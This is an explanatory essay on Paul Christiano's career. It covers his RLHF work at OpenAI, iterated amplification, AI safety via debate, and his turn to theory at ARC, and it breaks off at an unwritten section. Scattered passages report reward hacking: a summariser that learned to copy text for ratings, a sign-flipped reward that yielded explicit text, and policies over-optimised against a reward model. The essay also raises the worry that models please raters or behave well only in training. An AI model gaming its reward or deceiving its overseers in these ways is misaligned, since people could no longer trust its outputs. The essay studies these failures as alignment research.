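# What Paul Christiano's Work at the Alignment Research Center Shows About His Years at OpenAI

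## The question and the people and organisations involved

Paul Christiano is a computer scientist who works on alignment, the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system try to do what the people using it intend. From 2017 to January 2021 he worked at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method trains a model to produce outputs that get high scores from a second model, which is trained on people's comparisons of outputs. After leaving OpenAI, he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers work mostly with mathematics and very small neural networks.

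Christiano's work at OpenAI looks quite different from his work at ARC. He told TIME that he and his colleagues at OpenAI began with simulated robots and games, where learning by trial and error already worked well, and then moved on to language models. At ARC he turned to problems that a person can work on with pen and paper. The difference raises the question of what part OpenAI played in the change. The company may have made possible work that he could not have done elsewhere, it may have kept him from work he would rather have done, or it may have had little to do with the change.

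### Alignment, frontier models and compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A training program, rather than a person, changes these numbers step by step so that the network's outputs score better. Developers therefore know how well a network scores without knowing why. In *returning to arc* (2026), Christiano gives the example of a large language model that solves randomly generated mathematics problems at a high rate. Developers can measure this rate by running the model, but nobody can work it out by analysing the model's arithmetic.

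Alignment is hard because the score only stands in for what people want. TIME describes an older worry that a system told to maximise a paper-clip factory's output might take the order literally and turn everything on Earth into paper clips. Training on human rankings eased that worry, since nobody has to write the goal down any more. But people can rank only what they are able to judge, and a model may learn to please the people ranking its answers.

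The word "try" in the definition separates alignment from competence. A model that gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug because it has the pharmacology wrong is incompetent. If the model contains the correct information but gives the wrong dose because that answer earns a better rating, it is misaligned. The output could be identical in both cases, which is one reason a researcher might want more than experiments on outputs. The Alignment Research Center accordingly defines its goal, "intent alignment", by what models are trying to do. It wants models that are helpful and honest and do not try to manipulate or deceive people.

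Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment of text in the training data. Training a model with one billion parameters on twenty billion fragments therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, and ten times the parameters with ten times the text takes a hundred times as many. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, trained with computing power that few companies have.

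Whether an experiment needed OpenAI depends on the year someone ran it. Christiano recalled that he moved to language models at about the same time as OpenAI trained GPT-1, the first of its GPT series, or slightly before. A university laboratory could now easily train a model of that size.

A laboratory like OpenAI supplies more than compute. To find out how a frontier model responds to a new training method, a researcher needs the model's weights, and usually engineers and paid human raters as well. A theorist needs much less. ARC's researchers are dissatisfied with an algorithm as soon as they can see any plausible way it could eventually break down, so they can reject most candidates without running them.

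### From Berkeley to OpenAI, ARC and government

Christiano trained as a theorist, earning his doctorate in learning theory, the branch of computer science concerned with proving what learning algorithms can and cannot achieve. His dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant online learning*, completed at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017, studies systems that learn from the reports of many users, some of whom lie.

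The problem runs in rounds. In each round the algorithm makes a decision on behalf of one user from a set U, and that user reports a loss, a number for how badly the decision turned out. An unknown subset H of the users report honestly. The others may report whatever they like. Christiano looked for algorithms with a guarantee of this form:

total loss of the users in H ≤ total loss of H under the best single fixed strategy, picked in hindsight + a small extra term

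He found such algorithms for several standard problems, including collaborative filtering, in which a system uses some people's preferences to predict those of others. With his algorithms, honest users do nearly as well as if they had known one another in advance and pooled their data, and each manipulative user can do only a limited amount of damage. That limit can be much lower when the users form a social network with few links between the honest and the dishonest. Such guarantees have to hold whatever the dishonest users do, and they come from proofs, which no amount of compute could have replaced.

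Christiano was interested in alignment before he joined OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, profiled him while he was a doctoral student. He was then working on how people could measure whether machines smarter than humans do what humans want.

Accounts of Christiano's position at OpenAI differ a little. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has written that he "led alignment research" there from 2017 to 2021. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him on the podcast AXRP (2021), said that he went to OpenAI to do alignment research and was "eventually running" its language model alignment team. Filan's version is more specific and probably closer to the truth. The difference has some bearing on the question because the head of a team has more say over projects, and less time for his own work, than a new researcher,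 who fits into projects that other people have partly chosen.

In *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (paulfchristiano, 2021), posted on 26 April, Christiano wrote that he had left OpenAI at the end of January and now worked full-time on ARC. He was its only researcher and was concentrating on theory, but he expected to implement and study techniques that came out of the theory, "maybe starting quite soon". ARC later also tested the capabilities of other organisations' frontier models, and the team that did so became a separate organisation, METR.

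In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then the US Secretary of Commerce, appointed Christiano head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST. His job, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, was to design and conduct tests of frontier models, above all for capabilities that matter to national security. In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Rob Wiblin, introducing a set of lectures by Christiano in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), described leading ARC as Christiano's primary role.

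### What a change of workplace can show

When a researcher changes employers and begins a different kind of work, the change of employer is an obvious possible explanation. The researcher's education and long-standing interests mostly stay the same, so they do not easily explain a change that coincides with the move. Employers also differ in what they provide and what they ask for in return, and either could influence someone's research.

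Christiano's case is somewhat more informative than a single switch because he did theory before OpenAI, took up experiments there, and concentrated on theory again afterwards. Psychologists who experiment on one subject at a time create this pattern on purpose by introducing a treatment and then withdrawing it, because a behaviour that comes and goes with the treatment is hard to explain as gradual drift. In those experiments the psychologist decides when the treatment stops, but Christiano himself chose when to leave OpenAI, and he also designed the organisation he moved to. If he left because he wanted to do theory, the theory he did at ARC is poor evidence that OpenAI had been holding it back.

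The evidence also comes from only one person, and there is no control. Nobody can observe what Christiano would have done if he had stayed at OpenAI after January 2021, or if he had spent 2017 to 2021 at a university. Labour economists compare workers who change firms to separate the firm's influence from the worker's, but they can follow many thousands of workers, so individual motives partly cancel out, which can't happen with a single worker.

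By 2021 Christiano had four more years of results to react to, including his own, and language models had become far more capable. Several of his collaborators left OpenAI at about the same time to found Anthropic, another AI company, so his situation there would have changed even if he had stayed. ARC had only one researcher early on and could not train frontier models, so its initial concentration on theory could reflect what it lacked as much as anything OpenAI had demanded.

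Other evidence can supply part of the missing comparison. Christiano's writing from before 2017 gives a baseline, and the theory he wrote while at OpenAI is direct evidence about whether the company prevented such work. His former colleagues are the closest thing to a control group, because they knew much the same results in 2020 and went on to work with different resources, though none of them is a close match for him.

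### Four explanations of the turn to theory

The division into four explanations is a device introduced here for sorting the evidence. It is not Christiano's own account of his career.

According to the **enabling explanation**, OpenAI's models and staff let Christiano do empirical work he could not have done elsewhere, and when he left, that work ended and theory was what he could still do. In 2021 he said he expected ARC to implement its techniques soon. This fits the explanation reasonably well, because it suggests he still saw a use for experiments.

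The **constraining explanation** is that OpenAI's needs and his duties there kept Christiano from doing the theoretical work he would have chosen. The strongest version, that he could do no theory there at all, is doubtful. The list of papers on his website includes *AI safety via debate* (2018), a largely theoretical proposal from his OpenAI years, alongside experimental work such as *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences* (2019). A weaker version, that he had some time for theory but much less than he wanted, is still possible.

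On the **planned-return explanation**, Christiano went to OpenAI to get empirical alignment research started and always meant to go back to theory. This is close to his own account in *AMA*, where he answered readers' questions in spring 2021 and wrote that he had "generally expected" to return to conceptual and theoretical work. He knows his own intentions best, but he gave this account after he had left, when it is easy to remember a plan as firmer than it was.

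The **research-results explanation** is that by 2020 Christiano had learned enough from his research about the limits of existing methods to see a different problem as the important one, and that he would have turned to it wherever he worked. This explanation is credible only if an identifiable research result came before the move.

Each explanation leads to different expectations about the work he did after leaving.

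| Explanation | Subject | Method | Compute needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling | Questions that the OpenAI experiments raised, so far as he can pursue them without large models | Theory as a substitute, with a return to experiments whenever he gets access to large models | Low because he cannot get more |
| Constraining | Questions he had put aside at OpenAI, with little immediate use to a company | Theory, in clearly greater quantity than before 2021 | Low, so that he could have done the work at OpenAI if he had had the time |
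| Planned return | Theoretical questions he already had before 2017 | Theory, while other people continue the experiments he started | Low by preference |
| Research results | A new problem that begins from a specific failure of the earlier methods | Whatever the problem requires | Whatever the problem requires, and the same at any employer |

The compute column looks like the most objective of the three, but on its own it settles little. Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it was more likely under the first. In symbols, for explanations A and B and evidence E:

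P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

ARC's research needed little compute. Suppose, for illustration, that this had a 90% chance if the constraining explanation is right and an 80% chance if the enabling explanation is right. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, and a reader who started at even odds between the two would end at about 53 to 47. The reason for the low compute is stronger evidence than the amount. The enabling explanation becomes considerably more likely if Christiano went back to large models as soon as someone offered him access, and less likely by a similar amount if he had access and kept to proofs. A draft of ARC's first problem written before January 2021 would support the research-results explanation and count against any account in which the move itself created the interest.

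More than one of the explanations can be true. Christiano's job at OpenAI could have enabled his experiments while leaving him less time for theory. He could have always intended to return to theory, while his duties at OpenAI influenced when he left and the results of 2020 influenced which problem he worked on after leaving.

The two explanations differ more clearly on what would have happened if Christiano had gone straight from Berkeley to a place like ARC in 2017. If the constraining explanation is mostly right, ARC's theory would have arrived some years earlier. If the research-results explanation is mostly right, he would have started without the findings that led him to ARC's first problem, and might well have spent those years on a different one.

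## Learning from human feedback at OpenAI, 2017 to 2021

Christiano first wrote about training AI systems on human judgments in 2015, before he worked at OpenAI. He later explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align a system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to produce highly rated actions. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system could behave well in training but later do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to objected instead that human judgments were too expensive for such training to be practical. The more elaborate schemes he favoured also depended on human judgments, so he could not build any of them until someone had shown that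 the basic version worked.

### How RLHF works

Researchers call the model they are training the policy. If the policy summarizes web posts, they show a person two or more summaries of the same post and ask which is best. They ask for a choice rather than a score because Christiano, Leike and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that people could compare two outputs much more consistently than they could score them.

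A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It gives each output a single number r, and the gap between two numbers fixes the probability that a person prefers one output to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / [e^r(A) + e^r(B)] = 1 / [1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))]

Chess ratings work in much the same way. The gap between two players' ratings determines the chance that one beats the other, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions.

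Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.4. The predicted chance that a person prefers A depends on the gap of 0.8, and is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so it is 0.37 if the person picks A and 1.17 if they pick B. If they pick B, training pushes B's score up and A's score down, each in proportion to the 0.69 probability the model had given to A. With a step size of 0.5, the scores would become 0.855 for A and 0.745 for B, and the predicted chance of A would fall to about 53%. In practice, training changes the network's weights rather than the scores themselves, so each comparison also moves the scores of similar summaries, which is why a few thousand comparisons can have a large effect.

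Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy generates a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Nobody has to read the summaries at this stage, so the loop can run millions of times.

The weak point is that the reward model is reliable only for outputs like the ones people have compared. If training goes on long enough, the policy will find outputs that score well and that people would dislike. Researchers who work with language models therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

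R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y is the summary, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the summary, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it. β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for drifting from the original model. The best policy under this rule multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. With β at 0.1 and the original scores of 1.2 and 0.4, ideal training would raise the odds of A over B by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000. With β at 1, the factor would be only 2.2.

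*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test without the penalty, in which the reward came from a program that recognised positive reviews. The policy ended up writing strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

### Simulated robots and Atari games

When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered a more cautious project in which a program would stand in for the human judges. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using real people from the start would be more persuasive. Christiano then ran the project with Amodei and others at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

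Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened. They typically took three to five seconds to answer. The agents never saw the true reward, and in the Atari games the researchers blacked out the on-screen score. The policies started from random weights, so there was no penalty for drifting from an original model. The researchers kept the reward model up to date by collecting new comparisons as the policy changed. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

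On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents improved substantially on most of them, but they never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, agents trained with human feedback did better than those trained with the standard algorithm, because the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing another car.

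The method was meant for goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. For these goals, the researchers judged the behavior themselves. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. Another test showed that the judging had to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely.

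None of this took much computing power. Judging by the layer sizes in the paper, the reward model for Atari had roughly 65,000 parameters. Training on one game took about a day on a rented machine with a single graphics processor (GPU) and cost about $25, and the five hours of human judging cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Three hundred such runs would have cost $7,500 in compute, which a university group could have afforded. Academic groups had already trained agents on human comparisons, though in simpler settings. So the 2017 paper gives the enabling explanation little support as far as compute goes. OpenAI mostly contributed people, including a manager who pushed for the bolder version and colleagues who knew how to get reinforcement learning to work.

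### The move to language models

Christiano wanted to apply the method to language models and hoped to finish in the first half of 2018, a timeline that was, by his own estimate, about 2.5 times too optimistic. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind the first GPT models, helped him build a prototype on an older type of network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time and, by Christiano's account, was more convinced than he was that language was the most important domain. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which had to build a lot of infrastructure for large language models while OpenAI was still developing GPT-2. So the move to language was partly Irving's project, and it depended on tools that few other employers could have offered in 2018.

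The 2019 paper used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Five thousand human choices were enough to train it to continue a passage of fiction in a given style. Judges preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment, and 86% when it was vivid description.

Summarization went less well. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model produced summaries of Reddit posts that judges preferred to human-written ones 96% of the time. The rate was this high because the model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The researchers had told the labellers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Some labellers also seem to have used copying as a quick check on accuracy. A simple program that returned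 the first three sentences of the text did slightly better than the trained model. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had not rewarded the quality the researchers wanted.

An accident in the same project showed how literally training follows the reward. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish. But it also flipped the sign of the drift penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English while training pushed it toward the lowest possible ratings. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever opening it was given. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

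Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team, which was called Reflection. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), was largely an attempt to fix problems in the 2019 work. The researchers collected comparisons in large batches and stayed in close touch with the labellers, answering their questions in a shared chat room. In 2019, labellers choosing among four summaries had picked the same one as the researchers only around 40% of the time. In 2020, labellers made a simpler choice between two summaries and agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

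People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, to Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate those users, the figure was 43%. A larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, was preferred about 65% of the time after a correction for its longer summaries. It also wrote good summaries of news articles without being trained on them.

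The team also tested how far it could optimise against a reward model by training a range of policies against an earlier version with weaker and weaker drift penalties. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the predicted scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. This is probably the most relevant result in the three papers for Christiano's later work, because it measures a failure he had expected on theoretical grounds, in which a learned stand-in for human judgment stops working when a policy is optimised against it too strongly.

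| Paper | Size of the reward model | Human choices collected | Stated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | About 65,000 parameters for Atari (estimated from layer sizes) | 700 per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game | One GPU for about a day per Atari run |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 774 million | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries | No total; two million training episodes per run |
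| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion | 64,832 | About 320 GPU-days for reinforcement learning on the larger model |

The last figure excludes the computation used to train the language model that the team started from. By the usual rule of thumb, training 6.7 billion parameters on, say, 300 billion fragments of text takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations. OpenAI had already done that training, and it sold access to GPT-3 without publishing the weights, so an outsider could not have run the 2020 experiment on the same model. The 2019 experiment depended less on being at OpenAI, because OpenAI published that version of GPT-2 about a month before the paper came out. Florian Böhm and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, independently trained a summariser that same year using human ratings of about 2,500 summaries.

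An outside group also could not have made up for a smaller model just by hiring more labellers. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The enabling explanation is therefore right for the 2020 work.

### The team that aligned GPT-3

In autumn 2020 Christiano posted a job advertisement titled *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. GPT-3 was OpenAI's newest language model, and businesses were already building on it. It was trained to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it produced helpful text only when the prompt made such text likely.

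Christiano thought his team was studying the right kind of system because it resembled the ones he worried about. If a scaled-up version of the same technology could one day be dangerous, researchers could work on the central problems directly, without relying on speculative analogies. He told applicants that this was "not meant to be a warm-up problem". He also liked taking ideas all the way to a product, since the team would find out whether they worked in practice.

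In the same advertisement, Christiano wrote that GPT-3's misalignment mattered to OpenAI's "bottom line" because a model that tried to help would make a much better product. The company's interest gave the team money, a deployed system to work on and colleagues who cared whether it succeeded. The commercial value of helpfulness was less obvious in 2020 than it seems now. One reader replied that he would pay for the best possible text predictor, but not for one that OpenAI had muddied with its notion of helpfulness. Christiano answered that only a minority of customers wanted to predict internet text.

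The team had seven members and employed about 70 people to supply training data. Christiano put about 20% of the team's effort into applying basic methods to the commercial product and 60% into tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, such as summarising texts that the labellers didn't have time to read. The remaining 20% went to conceptual research and experiments in which people debated each other to help a judge assess hard questions.

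This split counts against the strong form of the constraining explanation, since only a fifth of the effort served the product directly and the largest share went to a research problem that Christiano cared about. It fits the weak form well enough, because if his own week looked like his team's, he had at most a day for theory, and running the team must have reduced that. Teams also tend to present themselves at their most ambitious in job advertisements, so the real share of product work may have been higher.

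In the advertisement, Christiano wrote that probably the biggest open problem was whether and how human overseers can use knowledge that a model acquired in training. That is very close to the first problem ARC worked on, eliciting latent knowledge. He described it while still at OpenAI, which favours the research-results explanation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about alignment, had called the 2020 summarisation paper "directly, straight-up relevant to real alignment problems". Christiano quoted this praise in the advertisement but added in a comment that Yudkowsky still considered the team "pretty doomed".

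### Did RLHF mainly speed up commercial AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, at the end of November 2022. Christiano published his defence of the research on the forum LessWrong on 25 January 2023. As of 2026, RLHF and its variants are a routine part of training commercial chatbots, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Christiano was answering the objection that a method for making models do what people want also makes them easier to sell. Sales would attract investment, which would speed up research, and dangerous systems would arrive before anyone knew how to control them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made this objection in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's effect was like adding on the order of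 $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities. He added that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system in the meantime, apart from Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI.

Christiano replied that RLHF mattered much less to ChatGPT than people assumed. He wrote that training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well, and that ChatGPT drew so much attention because it was easy to use, talked directly to ordinary users and ran on a much better model than they had seen before. He also thought someone else would soon have used RLHF anyway. He doubted that holding it back would be wise, and compared the idea to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters turn against them. He argued that faster investment would later make up for part of any delay, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to invest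 once they noticed.

Christiano and Habryka disagree mainly about whether imitation could have replaced human feedback. The 2020 paper does not settle this. Its feedback models clearly beat its imitation models, which seems to support Habryka, but the imitation models had learned from ordinary Reddit users, and Christiano was talking about imitating good dialogues. The team could not afford an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations for comparison. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, whose erratic behaviour made it, in his view, commercially unviable. His inference relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF.

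In 2020, Christiano told applicants that GPT-3's misalignment affected OpenAI's bottom line, but in 2023 he wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". The two claims are in some tension. Both can be true if misalignment cost OpenAI money but cheaper methods than RLHF could have fixed most of it, though each claim also suited the occasion on which he made it.

Habryka's and Christiano's estimates of the effect were closer than their arguments had suggested. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have added 2% to 5% to that. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released, while Habryka thought eight to sixteen. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress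 by a few tenths of a percent over the period, perhaps a few days in all. These are all guesses, and Christiano called his own a wild one. He is more convincing than Habryka on whether others would have come up with the idea without him, because Böhm's group reached a similar method independently, but Habryka's point about working production systems is harder to dismiss.

Christiano has been fairly open about the downsides of this work. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), that the attention ChatGPT drew was probably bad on balance, although it had also prompted governments to start preparing. He said in the same interview that RLHF mostly sped up a natural step that people were going to take at some point. He told TIME that empirical work on alignment was not yet well developed in those years, which fits the planned-return explanation.

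Christiano argued that RLHF was useful mainly because it helped prepare for harder methods, and this was the point on which he conceded the most. He had expected methods such as debate and splitting hard questions into easier ones to start working in an interesting way on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models. He told Habryka that he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work did not go well even on GPT-3, so he could have waited for larger models and spent the time on approaches that work at small scale. OpenAI's models in 2020 were large enough for RLHF but, by his later estimate, too small for much of what he wanted to build on it.

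## Amplification and debate: theory written inside OpenAI

RLHF works only as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Christiano was thinking about cases where they can't before he joined OpenAI. In *My research methodology*, a 2021 post, he lists the ideas that had gradually made alignment look less hopeless to him. One was to evaluate an AI system's actions rather than their outcomes. Later he came to believe that people with AI assistants could make better judgments than people alone. By the end of 2016 he had written blog posts about both ideas. The posts on the first describe approval-directed agents, which choose whatever action a human overseer would rate most highly, and the posts on the second describe amplification.

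OpenAI therefore gets no credit for either idea, but Christiano kept developing amplification there. When Bergal (2019) interviewed him, he was on the company's safety team and working on amplification.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train an AI model on questions that people may judge badly if they try to answer them directly. One example is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport, where the results take about ten years to come in. A person splits the question into smaller ones, such as how useful each design would be, what it would cost and what could go wrong. Copies of the model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines the answers. Combining them takes value judgments, such as how much disruption during construction is acceptable, and the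 model is supposed to learn those too.

In the paper, Amplify^H(X) denotes a person H working with several copies of a model X. X learns to imitate the answers they give together. This makes X a better assistant, so the person and the copies give better answers, which X then learns to imitate. Nobody has to know the right answer to the original question at any stage.

One of the paper's tasks is simple enough to follow by hand. A rule σ sends each number to another number:

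| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The question is where 1 ends up after five steps. The expert can look up single steps and knows one way to split the problem, into two steps, two more, and then one. So the expert asks X where 1 goes in two steps (to 6), asks X where 6 goes in two steps (to 5), and looks up the last step, from 5 to 8.

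At the start X answers at random, so the expert gets only the two-step and three-step questions right, because those need nothing but look-ups. X learns to copy these answers. The expert can then answer questions of four to seven steps correctly, and X learns those too. After three more such stages, X can handle 63 steps, the most in the experiment. Splitting a 63-step question all the way down would take 31 splits, but during training the expert makes only one split per question, because X already answers the halves directly.

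Errors accumulate. If X is right 98% of the time on short questions, an expert who needs two of its answers will be right about 96% of the time, and X, which learns by imitating the expert, can at best match that. The paper reports a slight loss of accuracy like this at each level. To use less of the expert's time, Christiano and his co-authors trained another network to predict how the expert splits questions and combines answers. This network, working with copies of X, produced most of the training data.

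The researchers tried the method on five puzzles, including this one with 64 numbers and another that involved finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. A hand-written program took the expert's place and split the questions. X learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a network trained directly on the correct answers, although each question took about twice the computation. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-written program, while the directly trained network needed tens of millions of correct answers.

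The result is good evidence that training can stay stable when the target changes as the model improves, which was a real worry. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it is no evidence that people can split interesting questions, because the method for splitting every puzzle was built into their program. For real questions, they rely on an argument that the split doesn't have to be efficient, because X can learn from ten copies that together do even slightly better than one.

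Judging by the layer sizes in the paper, the network had about 28 million parameters, a quarter as many as GPT-1. One run took at most about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations by the usual rule of thumb, including those for generating answers. That is some 30,000 times less than the estimate for training the 6.7-billion-parameter language model behind the summarization work, and a university group could easily have paid for a run.

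### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, who later started the language team at OpenAI, was the first author of *AI safety via debate*, the company's other main proposal for questions that people cannot judge alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) wrote that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. Beth Barnes, an OpenAI researcher who worked on debate with Christiano, still described the two as closely related when AXRP interviewed her in 2021. Amplification requires a person to think of useful smaller questions, while debate leaves this to an opponent with a strong incentive to find the weak point.

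In debate, two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy said the most true and useful things, and one copy's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for both copies is to tell the truth, and after training users can skip the debate and just read the answer.

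Counting prime numbers shows why a short debate can settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. Asked to break the total down, she says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The four is correct, so Bob challenges the three. She splits it into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the two. She splits that into one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob challenges the second, and she has to claim that 15 or 16 is prime. The judge checks only that number. Four splits are enough for 16 numbers, and 30 for a billion. If Alice had given the true total, Bob would have had no false figure to challenge.

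Irving and his co-authors put this in the terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve. If q is the question, H is the judge's verdict and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are the statements, Alice wins with best play when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice can open with a statement that leaves her an answer to whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge sides with her. A judge with limited time can solve only problems in the class P when working alone, but can solve every problem in PSPACE with the help of a debate. PSPACE is the class of problems that need only a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The two-sentence proof follows from a textbook theorem. The result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, and the paper presents it only as an analogy.

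The paper also reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. The two debaters saw the whole image, and each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely. They then took turns revealing pixels, and the judge picked the one of the two digits that better fitted those pixels. A search program chose the debaters' moves by trying 10,000 continuations before each one, so the debaters needed no training.

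| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side's wins, liar not committed to a digit | Honest side's wins, liar committed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The rise from 59.4% to 74.4% is a fairer comparison than the usually quoted rise from 59.4% to 88.9%. The judge chose among ten digits both with random pixels (59.4%) and in debates without commitment (74.4%), but between only two in debates with commitment (88.9%). The gain is still clear, given that the liar picked half the pixels in order to mislead. Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. The rules allowed only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not prove that a digit was not an 8 by pointing to a dark spot where an 8 would have a line.

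People at OpenAI also played an informal version with photographs of cats and dogs, in which each debater could talk freely but reveal only one pixel. The honest side usually won. Neither game required much computing power, and neither tested whether people can judge arguments about things they don't understand.

### Debates between people

Language models in 2019 could not argue well enough for a serious test, so the OpenAI team used people as debaters. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the work of the second half of that year in *Writeup*. The team took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems with surprising answers. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same. One debater who understood the problem defended the right answer,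 and another defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges without that understanding to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after reading for at most ten minutes.

The first debates were unstructured, and the crowd workers who judged the transcripts tended to rush. But the debates also failed with clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour judging. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and kept returning to their most persuasive point. The team responded by making debaters break their arguments into claims. Each round dealt with one disputed claim, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

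This made ambiguous wording more of a problem. In one debate the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, displaces more water and makes the tub overflow. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub won't necessarily overflow. If it includes the air, the amount of displaced water doesn't change. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

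To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which step the debater will attack, so it has to settle on one meaning or risk contradicting itself. Programs are easy to copy, but with human debaters the team relied on teammates who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, or replayed rounds. In theory, cross-examination extends debate to a class of problems called NEXP, which complexity theorists believe is larger than PSPACE.

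### Obfuscated arguments

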